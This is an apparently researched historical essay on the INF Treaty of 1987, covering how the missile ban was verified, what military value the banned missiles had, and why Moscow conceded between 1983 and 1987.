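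In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this method as an example of verification by physical measurement, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. They know of no comparable method for AI systems.

Satellites also helped monitor the same kind of base. For the first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to display its SS-25s at a chosen base. Within six hours of a request, Soviet crews had to open the roofs of the missile shelters there and drive the missiles and launchers into the open.

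### Why a ban was easier to check than a limit

The earlier Reykjavik plan would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads, enough for 33 SS-20s. Washington would have learned little from finding one SS-20 in Siberia, because to prove a violation it would have needed to find more than 33 at about the same time. The Soviet Union could also have kept training crews, making spare parts and testing missiles, any of which could have supported a larger, hidden force.

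After the final deadline in 1991, a single SS-20 anywhere outside a museum would have violated the treaty, as would a test flight or a new missile stage leaving a factory. Either side could still have kept a secret stockpile, but it could not have tested the missiles or trained openly with them, so their reliability would have become harder to judge as they aged.

American officials thought this difference mattered for the next treaty, START, which was to reduce long-range missiles without abolishing them. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, and Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that START might well need some form of inspection "anytime, anywhere". James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, also thought such a system would probably be right.

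A ban is harder to verify when a similar weapon stays legal. Inspectors needed the scanner and the neutron detectors because the Soviet Union kept the SS-25, which resembled the banned SS-20. If the treaty had banned both, any missile of that general size and shape would have been suspect, and inspectors would not have needed to measure its second stage.

### What inspectors could not see

According to Lajoie, his agency's inspectors could say "with great certitude" what was happening at a listed site. They could not go anywhere else, even to a warehouse that looked suspicious from above. Lajoie thought satellites were by far the more crucial tool because they covered the whole country.

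Some of the listed places were also partly closed to inspectors. They could not enter the plants at Votkinsk and Magna, or make short-notice visits to former production plants elsewhere. They did not track the warheads on their return home. The treaty gave them no right to search the armed forces of other countries for similar missiles.

Early in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union had just finished destroying. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also turned out to have some. American inspectors had been visiting Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since the summer of 1988, but the visits were not designed to find missiles belonging to the local armies. The On-Site Inspection Agency's 1994 report claims only that all "declared" shorter-range systems were gone.

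Moscow said the ban did not cover the missiles because it had handed them over to its allies before signing the treaty. Washington complained that Moscow had acted in bad faith by not mentioning them during the talks. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a separate report on the matter in September 1991. By then the United States had finished destroying its own missiles on schedule, so the dispute had not stopped the treaty from being carried out.

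The Soviet argument had some basis, because the United States had insisted that West Germany's Pershing IAs were outside a two-sided treaty, and the same reasoning could apply to Bulgaria's SS-23s. But the negotiators on both sides had known about the Pershing IAs. If Soviet forces held nuclear warheads for the SS-23s, as American forces did for the Pershing IAs, the clause about re-entry vehicles might have applied in the Bulgarian case too.

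The missiles were few compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed, and they did not restore the force it had lost. They are still evidence against the view that the inspections could have caught any hidden missile, because Washington learned of them from the governments that held them, after political change in Eastern Europe.

### Washington retreats from "anywhere, anytime"

The restriction to listed sites was partly an American choice. In its March 1987 draft treaty, the United States asked for short-notice access to suspected sites beyond those each side had declared. The Soviet draft of 23 April also included on-site inspection, a change in Soviet policy. Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban in July, and in August the United States withdrew the broadest form of its demand for access to suspected sites.

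The public explanation for narrower inspection rights was that a worldwide ban needed less intrusive checks than a limit. That was a good argument, but inspection rights were mutual, so a right to go anywhere would have let Soviet officers ask to enter American intelligence sites, weapons laboratories and private factories. Both considerations became pressing in the same few months, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. START suggests that concern about exposing American sites mattered a good deal. It limited missiles instead of banning them, and several senior Americans had told the Senate that it might need inspection anytime and anywhere, but the treaty signed in 1991 gave neither side so broad a right.

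Harahan's history documents the fears about exposure, mostly from the months after the August decision. In December 1987, the military task force noted that the chiefs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps were concerned about Soviet inspectors on American bases. That concern was one of its reasons for putting the inspection agency in the Pentagon. One of the agency's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence, and the head of the FBI chose him.

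Companies worried about the inspections too. In June 1988 the Washington Post ran a story about the Hercules plant under the headline "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming". The wider Hercules complex made rocket motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman, three long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover. Hercules put a two-mile fence around the old Pershing area to separate it from the rest, and trained its managers and employees in security. Lajoie promised the local press that American escorts would make sure the inspectors did what they had to, "but no more".

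Managers at a Martin Marietta plant in Maryland that had once built Pershing launchers briefed more than 4,000 workers and held practice inspections before a Soviet team's one-day visit. At Cape Canaveral, Soviet inspectors could see only the former Pershing II launch complex, the missile assembly buildings and the road between them.

These precautions show that even narrow, escorted visits made American commanders and companies uneasy, and the original American proposal would have gone much further. They do not prove that fear of exposure caused the retreat in August 1987. Shevardnadze later wrote that he had not heard "a single complaint" that the inspections had compromised anyone's security. But he had helped make the treaty, which gave him a reason to say so, and he was describing the limited inspections that both sides had accepted.

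## How much military value did the missiles have?

The people who argued about the treaty used "military value" in several senses. One was a missile's performance, meaning its range, accuracy and speed. Another was its marginal military value, or what it added to its owner's other weapons. A third was how much the other side feared it. These can differ a lot. For example, an enemy may fear a missile for abilities the missile lacks. Even mistaken fear matters, because a weapon meant to deter works partly through the fear it causes.

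### What the missiles could do

Most of the argument was about four types, all with mobile launchers.

| Missile | Owner | Range | Warheads | Flight time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | About 5,000 km | 3 | About 11 minutes over 2,000 km |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 400 km in tests, up to 600 km when modified | 1 | About 5 minutes over 400 km |
| Pershing II | United States | About 1,800 km | 1 | About 10 minutes over 1,800 km |
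| GLCM | United States | About 2,500 km | 1 | More than 2 hours over 2,500 km |

The flight times are rough calculations. A ballistic missile on the path that needs the least energy takes about √(2R/g) seconds to reach a target R metres away, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and the short time the motor burns. The GLCM flew below the speed of sound, which is about 1,200 kilometres an hour near the ground.

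Richter puts the SS-20's accuracy at about 300 metres, close enough for a nuclear warhead to destroy an airfield or a port. Costlow (2024), in *The INF Treaty, Extended Deterrence, and Assurance*, adds that the SS-20 was essentially the SS-16, an intercontinental missile, without its third stage. American officials worried that Soviet crews could add the stage fairly easily and turn a regional force into one that could reach the United States.

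Bohlen and colleagues describe the GLCM as extremely accurate and hard to observe or intercept. The Pershing II also had a reputation for accuracy, and General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said it could hit "every building within the Kremlin". But it was uncertain how well the Pershing II would have worked in a war. According to Chekov's *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), the United States began mass production before testing had finished, and 9 of the 18 test launches showed technical problems.

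A Soviet paper of October 1987 put the real range of the Oka-U, a modified version of the SS-23 (which the Soviets called the Oka), at up to 600 kilometres. Its drafters advised against telling the Americans, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. So Washington had better grounds for counting the SS-23 as an INF missile than the test record suggested.

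### Why Soviet planners feared the Pershing II

At a closed meeting of Warsaw Pact defence ministers in October 1983, the Soviet minister, Dmitry Ustinov, called the new American missiles a means for a "decapitation strike", an attack that kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can order a reply. Three years later, Gorbachev told colleagues preparing for the Reykjavik summit that the Pershing II was "a gun to our temple". Soviet newspapers used similar language to influence Western opinion, but Ustinov and Gorbachev were speaking to allies and colleagues, so their remarks are better evidence of real fear.

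American policy gave the Soviets some grounds to fear a strike on their leaders. In August 1980 the press reported on Presidential Directive 59, in which President Carter had approved plans for limited nuclear strikes. The reports emphasised Soviet leaders and their communications as targets. Savranskaya and Blanton quote Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, who warned at the time that this could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, later said the purpose was to "clarify and personalize somewhat" the danger to Soviet decision-makers. A fast, accurate missile in West Germany looked well suited to such strikes.

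The Pershing II's threat to the Soviet leadership depended partly on whether it could reach Moscow. CIA analysts gave its nominal range as 1,800 kilometres in an internal memorandum, *Answer on Pershing II*, and added that the Soviets knew the contractor had originally claimed 2,500, enough to reach Moscow and some sites as far away as the Urals. Chekov finds that declassified American documents confirm the lower figure and concludes that the missile could not reach Moscow from southern West Germany. Bohlen and colleagues use the same range but write that it could reach the city's western edge.

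Distance explains most of this disagreement. Moscow is about 2,000 kilometres from the area around Stuttgart and Ulm where the Pershing IIs were normally based, so a missile fired from there would have fallen some 200 kilometres short. Hamburg is only about 1,780 kilometres from Moscow, so a crew that drove a launcher to the far north of West Germany might just have brought Moscow's western suburbs within range. Soviet officials also did not trust the American figure for the missile's range. According to a journalist whom Chekov cites, diplomats at the Soviet embassy in Washington never believed that the United States would build a missile that could not reach Moscow from Germany.

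Soviet leaders also overstated the Pershing II's speed. Ustinov and Gorbachev spoke of a flight time of five to six minutes. By the formula above, a missile covers only 450 to 650 kilometres in that time, less than the distance from southern Germany to the Soviet border. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defences, estimated 10 to 12 minutes to Moscow, which fits the distance. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* summarises a US government review that put the flight time to hardened targets in the western Soviet Union at as little as eight minutes. This is also plausible, because a missile covers about 1,100 kilometres in eight minutes. By comparison, new Soviet radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from the United States.

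The Soviet Union took countermeasures. Chekov describes a radar upgrade that let it detect a Pershing II two or three minutes after launch. By Votintsev's figures, this would have left seven to ten minutes before the missile hit Moscow. Two new command systems, Kazbek and Perimeter, made it harder to paralyse Soviet nuclear forces by killing the leaders. The Soviet Union also moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where they could strike NATO's missiles before launch.

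Soviet fear of the Pershing II was probably sincere but exaggerated. A working Pershing II could have destroyed a command post or radar in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, but it could not have reached the Kremlin from its normal bases. The slower ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) worried Soviet leaders much less. Bohlen and colleagues recall that the Soviets ignored the first GLCMs to arrive in Britain in 1983, then walked out of the talks when the Pershing IIs reached West Germany. In 1986 Soviet officials suggested they might accept some GLCMs in Europe, but no Pershing IIs.

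### The share of each arsenal

One argument that the missiles had little military value is that the treaty removed only a small part of either arsenal. How small depends on what is counted. The broadest count includes the warheads for every missile destroyed, deployed or not, and comes to 846 American and 3,154 Soviet warheads.

The United States had nearly 23,600 warheads in 1987, according to stockpile totals the government later declassified. Outside researchers' estimates of the Soviet stockpile in the mid-1980s range from about 40,000 to 45,000. The missiles therefore carried about 3.6 per cent of the American warheads and 7 to 8 per cent of the Soviet ones.

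This rule probably overstates the Soviet loss, because many of the missiles were reserves, and some of these may not have had their own warheads. Richter's breakdown of the November 1987 data lists 979 of the 1,836 Soviet missiles as non-deployed. Chekov, relying on a Soviet diplomat's memoir, puts the number at 1,169 and says Moscow kept them for deployment shortly before or during a war.

The American share rises if the count covers only weapons in Europe. NATO was to retain 4,600 nuclear weapons there, according to Stars and Stripes' *Rogers wants tactical nuke upgrade* (1987). The United States had 429 INF missiles deployed in Europe when the treaty data were compiled, or about 8.5 per cent of the two figures combined. But many of the 4,600, such as artillery shells, could not reach the Soviet Union, and the INF missiles were the only American ground-launched missiles in Europe that could.

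The American loss can therefore be given as a share of either 3.6 or 100 per cent, but it matters more whether other weapons could do the same job.

### What NATO gave up

General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe until June 1987, thought they could not without substantial improvements. His reasoning began with flexible response, NATO's strategy of answering a Soviet attack in steps, so that the first use of nuclear weapons need not be an all-out exchange. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*, an interview article from April 1987, he went through the possible substitutes:

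- Soviet air defences would shoot down many aircraft, and those that got through would be less accurate than the missiles. Even with refuelling in the air, the American F-111 could reach only the three western military districts of the Soviet Union. NATO also needed these planes for conventional fighting.
- Air-launched cruise missiles were too heavy for the F-111. B-52 bombers could carry them, but Moscow would not be able to tell those B-52s from ones sent to start a full nuclear war.
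- Sea-launched cruise missiles were sometimes scarce, and their use was hard to coordinate.
- The United States had assigned NATO about 400 submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union could not tell these from the rest of the American submarine force, so it might take a limited strike for the start of an all-out one and fire everything it had.
- The Lance, a battlefield missile, could fly 115 kilometres. If the deal also took away the Pershing IAs, NATO would have 95 Lances against more than 1,200 Soviet missiles with ranges of up to 300 kilometres.
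- France would decide on the use of its nuclear weapons only at the last minute, and Britain might not want to use its strategic weapons for a limited strike.

Rogers accepted that the United States could destroy the same targets from elsewhere, but he doubted that it could do so in a way Moscow would recognise as limited. After he retired, he said the treaty gave up the weapon Moscow feared most, according to Stars and Stripes' *Rogers highly critical of INF treaty* (1988). In a speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty*, he warned that removing nuclear weapons from Western Europe would make it "safe for conventional war", in which he considered NATO the weaker side.

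Several well-known strategists shared the concern. Costlow recounts that Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reportedly said the treaty would leave a choice between conventional defeat and the use of strategic weapons. James Schlesinger supported ratification but told the Senate that Europe's protection would now depend more on long-range American forces. The scholar William Van Cleave opposed the treaty and thought both the long-range and conventional balances were already unfavourable. Colin Gray complained that NATO was removing a critical option between its conventional forces and America's intercontinental weapons.

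Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger criticised the deal from outside government. Secretary of State George Shultz answered them in TIME's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger* (1987), saying "We should collect our winnings". That October, Kissinger wrote that saving the alliance after an agreement would take creative diplomacy. Clark (1987), a former national security adviser to Reagan, sent him Kissinger's article and called it "compelling".

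Some critics knew that the numbers favoured the West. The Heritage Foundation's *INF Arms Control* criticised an earlier version of the deal that would have left each side 100 warheads. It counted 1,400 deployed Soviet warheads against 316 American missiles and admitted that the deal looked at first like the best the West had ever seen. Its objection was that the deal would separate, or "decouple", the American nuclear guarantee from Europe. This concerned what the American missiles did for the alliance, so the ratio of warheads did not address it.

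Supporters pointed to the weapons and troops that would remain. Edward Rowny, Reagan's adviser on arms control, listed aircraft, sea-launched missiles and nuclear weapons with ranges under 500 kilometres. Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, said the link between the United States and Europe did not depend on one weapon and pointed to the 330,000 American troops in Europe. Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, told the Senate that he could still deter an attack and defend Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*.

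Rogers and Galvin held the same command and disagreed, so a commander's opinion alone does not settle the matter. Galvin also had a reason to back the treaty, since his president had already signed it. The testimony of Jeane Kirkpatrick, the former ambassador to the United Nations, is more useful because she favoured ratification but still told the Senate that the treaty left Europe "somewhat more vulnerable" and the alliance "somewhat weaker". She supported it because she thought rejection would do more political damage.

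NATO's next requests also suggest a real loss. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted a new nuclear missile for aircraft and a longer-range successor to the Lance. The New York Review of Books asked why governments were using modernisation to regain what they had just negotiated away, since the new Lance would have almost the range of the banned shorter-range missiles. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, shared this concern, calling any such increase "impermissible" in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear Forces*. But the Lance successor, with a planned range of 450 kilometres, could not have reached the Soviet Union from West Germany, so it would have been a much better replacement for the Pershing IA than for the Pershing II.

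The GLCM was easier to replace, because the treaty still allowed its naval version, the Tomahawk. Chekov counts 350 nuclear Tomahawks on 86 American ships and submarines in January 1991, along with 1,700 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers. Together these were more than four times the 443 GLCMs destroyed, although many of the bomber weapons had other targets. Rogers's complaint that cruise missiles were too slow to catch mobile launchers and vulnerable to air defences also applied to the GLCM. The GLCM probably added little military value. Its added value was mainly political, because it spread the risk of hosting missiles among several allies.

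The Pershing II had no good substitute. Submarine missiles could also arrive quickly but carried the risk of misreading that Rogers described, and aircraft and cruise missiles were much slower. The Pershing II force was small and its reliability doubtful, so its loss hardly changed what the United States could destroy in an all-out war. But the loss removed NATO's best means of making a fast, limited strike on Soviet territory, and with it much of the fear that had given the missile its deterrent value.

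The "strategic insurance" argument of Bohlen and colleagues supports a lower estimate of the missiles' military value. They admit that the American case was harder than the Soviet one, because Washington had to convince its allies as well as deter Moscow. In their account, NATO deployed the missiles to fill a gap in its options and then returned to where it had started, with strong long-range forces and no modern INF missiles in Europe. If the gap was real in 1979, the treaty reopened it. The argument that the American loss was small therefore depends partly on the view that NATO had exaggerated the gap.

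The United States later gave up most of the weapons that were supposed to fill the gap left by the INF missiles. Costlow describes how it cancelled the new Lance and the new aircraft missile, then put the nuclear Tomahawks into storage. He sees this as a failure to keep the forces the treaty's supporters had relied on. But the United States made these cuts in 1990 and 1991, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen. The cuts reflect a smaller threat and are weak evidence of what the INF missiles were worth in 1987.

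### What the Soviet Union gave up

The Soviet Union gave up more missiles, but many of its senior officers thought the exchange was worthwhile because it removed the Pershing II. Savranskaya and Blanton explain that these officers considered the American missiles the most likely to trigger escalation to general nuclear war. The officers therefore valued removing that threat more than keeping the missiles they traded for it, though they may still have thought their own missiles useful.

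The SS-20 was the most capable weapon on either side, but some Soviet planners had come to doubt that any nuclear weapon would be useful in a European war. Official doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies by a General Staff research institute in 1968 and 1972 found that armies on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that radiation would kill most of the soldiers. A nuclear war would therefore waste the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Removing nuclear missiles from both sides could preserve that advantage, which was what Rogers feared.

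The SS-20's origins also suggest that military need was not the only reason for building it. Vitaly Kataev, a senior Communist Party official for the arms industry, recalled that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020) reports that Gorbachev later called the deployment "an unforgivable adventure". Hindsight may have partly shaped his judgement, since the SS-20 had by then led NATO to deploy the Pershing II in Europe.

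Akhromeyev went further in a 1991 interview, saying that even the General Staff had understood nuclear weapons to be political tools. The interview is summarised in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a collection commissioned by the Pentagon. If nuclear weapons were only political tools, none of them would have had military value, and we could learn nothing special about the SS-20 from the treaty. But General Gelii Batenin, who had worked under Akhromeyev, described detailed plans for nuclear strikes if the Soviets detected NATO preparing to launch. Commanders could think a nuclear war unwinnable and still plan to fight one, so weapons that suited those plans had some value to them.

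Soviet long-range forces could cover most of the SS-20's targets. In the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986), US intelligence agencies expected Moscow to replace nearly all its intercontinental missiles and bombers with better ones over the next decade. A document in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* lists new weapons that could also substitute for the SS-20, including heavy bombers and several kinds of cruise missile in flight tests. By January 1991, according to Chekov, the Soviet Union had 800 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers and 146 at sea.

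Other weapons could only partly replace the missiles, because a long-range warhead aimed at Europe could not also threaten the United States, and Gorbachev wanted a separate treaty to halve long-range forces. Sea power also came more naturally to the United States. Chekov quotes the analyst Michael Kofman's view that the treaty suited a maritime power and constrained a land power such as Russia. Still, the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads able to reach Western Europe, so the SS-20 probably added only modest military value there, even though it performed very well.

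The SS-20s in Asia were a different kind of concession because China gave up nothing in return, and the Pershing IIs and GLCMs in Europe did not threaten Soviet forces in Asia. The 162 missiles facing China could carry 486 warheads. Until July 1987 Moscow wanted to keep 100 warheads in Asia, so it evidently saw some use in them. In the early 1980s it had also considered putting SS-20s in Chukotka, near Alaska, to threaten American territory and force the Pershing IIs out of Europe.

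The insurance argument applies strongly to the force facing China. Bohlen and colleagues reason that an arsenal that could deter the United States could also deter China, whose arsenal was much smaller. This reasoning covers a response to a Chinese nuclear attack, but it is less convincing for a limited border war, where Moscow would have faced a version of Rogers's problem. The missiles in Asia therefore probably had moderate value, somewhat more than those in Europe.

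Soviet officers objected most to the loss of the SS-23. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, defence minister until May 1987, called the decision to include it in the treaty a "state crime". Akhromeyev and Chervov supported the treaty in general but condemned this part of it. Some of the officials asked to approve the decision never signed, even after months of pressure. Many resented that Gorbachev had bypassed them, so their anger reflected wounded pride as well as military loss.

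The SS-23 was new and mobile, and it filled a gap in range above the older Soviet battlefield missiles, which reached about 300 kilometres. Richter notes that the Soviet shorter-range missiles could threaten NATO's missiles, and Batenin said that destroying as many of NATO's launchers as possible was one of the first tasks in a war. Once NATO gave up the Pershing II and GLCM, there were fewer launchers to destroy, but Soviet forces would still have had NATO's airfields and Lance launchers to attack.

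The Soviet Union could have recovered much of the SS-23's capability legally, because the treaty did not ban a new missile with a range of 400 kilometres. Shevardnadze hinted at this in 1989, when he warned that if NATO modernised its nuclear weapons, Moscow might stop destroying its SS-23s or "create other systems". The officers who lost the SS-23 valued it, but the lasting military loss was mostly the time and money needed to build a replacement.

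## Why did Moscow accept in 1987 what it had refused in 1983?

From the start of the talks, Soviet negotiators wanted to keep the new American missiles out of Europe. Between 1983 and 1987, Moscow became willing to give up more to achieve this. In 1983 it offered to cut part of its force. By the end of 1987 it had agreed to give up all its INF missiles, including those facing China, and to let American officers inspect its bases. The United States changed its position much less, so the question is mainly about decisions in the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party and the country.

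### The concessions in order

| Date | Who moved | What they gave up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1985 | Soviet Union | Its boycott of the talks, which it had left in November 1983 |
| October 1985 | Soviet Union | Its demand for compensation for British and French nuclear forces |
| January 1986 | Soviet Union | All its intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but only as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons |
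| September 1986 | Soviet Union | Its refusal to allow on-site inspection of military activity on its own territory |
| October 1986 | Both | At Reykjavik, all intermediate-range missiles in Europe and all but 100 warheads each elsewhere, if they could also agree on missile defence |
| 28 February 1987 | Soviet Union | The link between INF and missile defence |
| April 1987 | Soviet Union | The SS-23 |
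| July 1987 | Soviet Union | Its last 100 warheads, in Asia |
| August 1987 | United States and West Germany | The broadest American inspection demands, and West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs |

In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise during what became known as the "walk in the woods". It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and required the United States to give up the Pershing II. The Pentagon opposed it and Moscow did not support it. In the autumn of 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ceiling of 420 warheads for each side. The Soviet Union offered to remove 572 warheads if NATO cancelled its 572 missiles.

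Bohlen and colleagues think Soviet leaders stonewalled in these years because they saw a good chance that protest in the host countries would stop the missiles for them. Western unity also alarmed the leaders. In Politburo minutes from 1983, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, one speaker warned that "an anti-soviet coalition is being formed". When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany that November, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

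Moscow agreed to return to the talks before Gorbachev took power. By the end of 1984 it was quietly signalling that it was ready, and in January 1985 Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister since 1957, agreed to resume negotiations. The talks reopened in March, the month Gorbachev became general secretary of the party.

The talks now covered INF, long-range weapons and missile defence. Moscow had insisted on including missile defence because of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme begun in 1983 on ways to shoot down ballistic missiles, including from space. Soviet leaders feared that SDI could help the United States strike first. They hoped to limit it by tying progress on INF and long-range weapons to progress on missile defence.

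Gorbachev made his first large concession in October 1985, on his first trip to the West as leader. He declared British and French nuclear forces "off the ledger" and suggested the two sides might settle INF separately from the other subjects. In Geneva, Soviet negotiators said the United States could keep 100 to 120 GLCMs in Europe for a limited time.

### The plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The first stage would halve the superpowers' long-range forces and eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Britain, France and China would join in the second stage.

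Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff. Marshal Akhromeyev had a few officers start work on it in secret in the spring of 1985, and they held it back until the leadership might accept it. According to Gorbachev's later spokesman, the drafters saw it much as some American officials had seen the zero option, as an offer the other side would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans did agree, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and because his own generals had written it, they found it hard to oppose the deep cuts he wanted.

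Reagan told his advisers not to call Gorbachev's abolition plan a publicity stunt, and Shultz warned sceptical officials that the president thought abolition was "a hell of a good idea". Gorbachev nevertheless came to believe that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda. Most allied governments and much of the administration were against it. Reagan's reply of 22 February took up only the INF part, which was the part that survived.

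Moscow next agreed to inspections on Soviet soil at the Stockholm talks on military exercises. Akhromeyev went there himself in August 1986 to announce the decision, and the agreement followed in September. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal. The agreement established the principle of mandatory on-site inspection a year before the INF negotiators wrote their own rules.

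### Reykjavik

On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest a quick meeting, and Reagan agreed, with conditions. Washington wanted Moscow to free Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist it had arrested as a spy, and a number of Soviet dissidents. *Notes from the Politburo Session*, by Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, records Gorbachev telling colleagues on 22 September that "we have swallowed the list", which had 25 names.

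Chernyaev also influenced the Soviet position for the summit. Holloway recounts in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* that Akhromeyev and two diplomats had drafted instructions that began with nuclear tests and space weapons. Chernyaev thought this would stun nobody. He advised Gorbachev to lead with a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons, offer to eliminate all medium-range missiles in Europe, and leave the British and French forces aside. Gorbachev rejected the draft and adopted most of Chernyaev's advice.

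The Americans did not expect Moscow to change its position. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that before the Reykjavik meeting, Shultz told Reagan to expect no more than preparation for a later summit. A White House specialist on the Soviet Union predicted that Gorbachev would be coy.

On 11 and 12 October Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. They also came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The deal failed over SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine its testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the technology once it worked. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American proposals would require "an exceptional level of trust".

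The INF agreement failed at Reykjavik because it was part of a single package with everything else discussed there. Reagan called this linkage "a major step backward" in a later order, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian). He had a point, because Gorbachev had suggested a separate INF agreement a year earlier.

### Untying the package

Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, argued for separating INF again in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. His reasons were mostly about American politics. In his view, the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that helped fund a rebel army in Nicaragua, had weakened Reagan, and hard-liners were running the administration. He thought only a bold initiative could produce any agreement before Reagan left office in January 1989. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests after a long pause,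 and he expected a dramatic offer to soften the reaction in Europe.

The Politburo met the next day, and translated notes of the meeting are in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking figure, said that Soviet defences would be no weaker without them. Gorbachev at first objected that he needed the SS-20s to delay SDI. Marshal Sokolov, the defence minister, brought up the British and French missiles. Gorbachev replied, "There will be no war with Britain or France. It is not possible."

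By the end of the session, Gorbachev had agreed to untie the package. He talked of announcing the decision in mid-March but did so two days after the session, on 28 February. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) suggests that the inner circle had probably settled the matter before the session. If so, Gorbachev's objection may have been partly for show.

Moscow agreed to give up the SS-23 in April 1987. Shultz, visiting Moscow, insisted that if the treaty did not cover this missile, the United States must have the right to deploy a similar one. Shevardnadze conceded in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day. They kept Akhromeyev out of the room until the talks had moved on to long-range weapons, though the next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout. On 16 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that the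 conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty" and apparently said nothing about the concession. The Politburo did not formally hear of it until 9 July.

Gorbachev gained a more obedient military in 1987. On 28 May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and other commanders who disliked the treaty.

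Time's *Now Super Zero* described Gorbachev as "the man who keeps saying yes," which NATO was not used to from a Soviet leader. Some European governments worried about where this would end, but NATO accepted the elimination of shorter-range missiles in June, partly because the alternative was new American deployments and more protests.

That left the 100 Soviet warheads in Asia. In July Gorbachev gave them up in written answers to an Indonesian newspaper editor. American officials were complaining at the time that Moscow had lost interest, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* noted that he did not ask the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from Japan, South Korea or the Philippines in return. Edward Rowny, Reagan's arms control adviser, recalled in an oral history for the U.S. Army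 Corps of Engineers that Japan and China had pressed Moscow to go to zero worldwide.

Gorbachev had already told Shultz in April that he would accept a worldwide ban, but Shultz seems to have had no instructions to take up the offer. So by the summer, Moscow's public claim to the 100 warheads was at least partly a bargaining position.

The rest was comparatively quick. In September Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed in principle on a treaty, and Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some INF missiles with conventional warheads. In October Gorbachev tried once more to win a concession on long-range weapons, accused the Americans of trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us", and refused to set a date for the summit. Five days later he wrote to Reagan proposing to hold it in the first ten days of December.

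### How much did NATO's missiles matter?

Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to imagine the same outcome without the Pershing II and GLCM deployments, and the order of events supports their view. As long as protest might stop the missiles, Moscow had no reason to make concessions for their removal. After they arrived, it returned to the talks and then dropped its demands one at a time.

According to Politburo records, Gorbachev argued on 26 February 1987 for a large offer because Western Europe would not otherwise agree to remove the Pershings. At a meeting shortly before Reykjavik, Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when the SS-20s were deployed, called the deployment "a major error in our European policy", according to notes that Der Spiegel published and National Review reprinted.

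Missiles that had only been proposed also influenced Moscow's decision. In 1987 the Pentagon proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range Pershing IBs and giving them to West Germany. When Gorbachev defended the SS-23 concession to the Politburo in July, he said it would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IB.

But the deployments at first made Moscow more stubborn. It answered with deployments of its own and made no important concession on substance for almost two years. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired".

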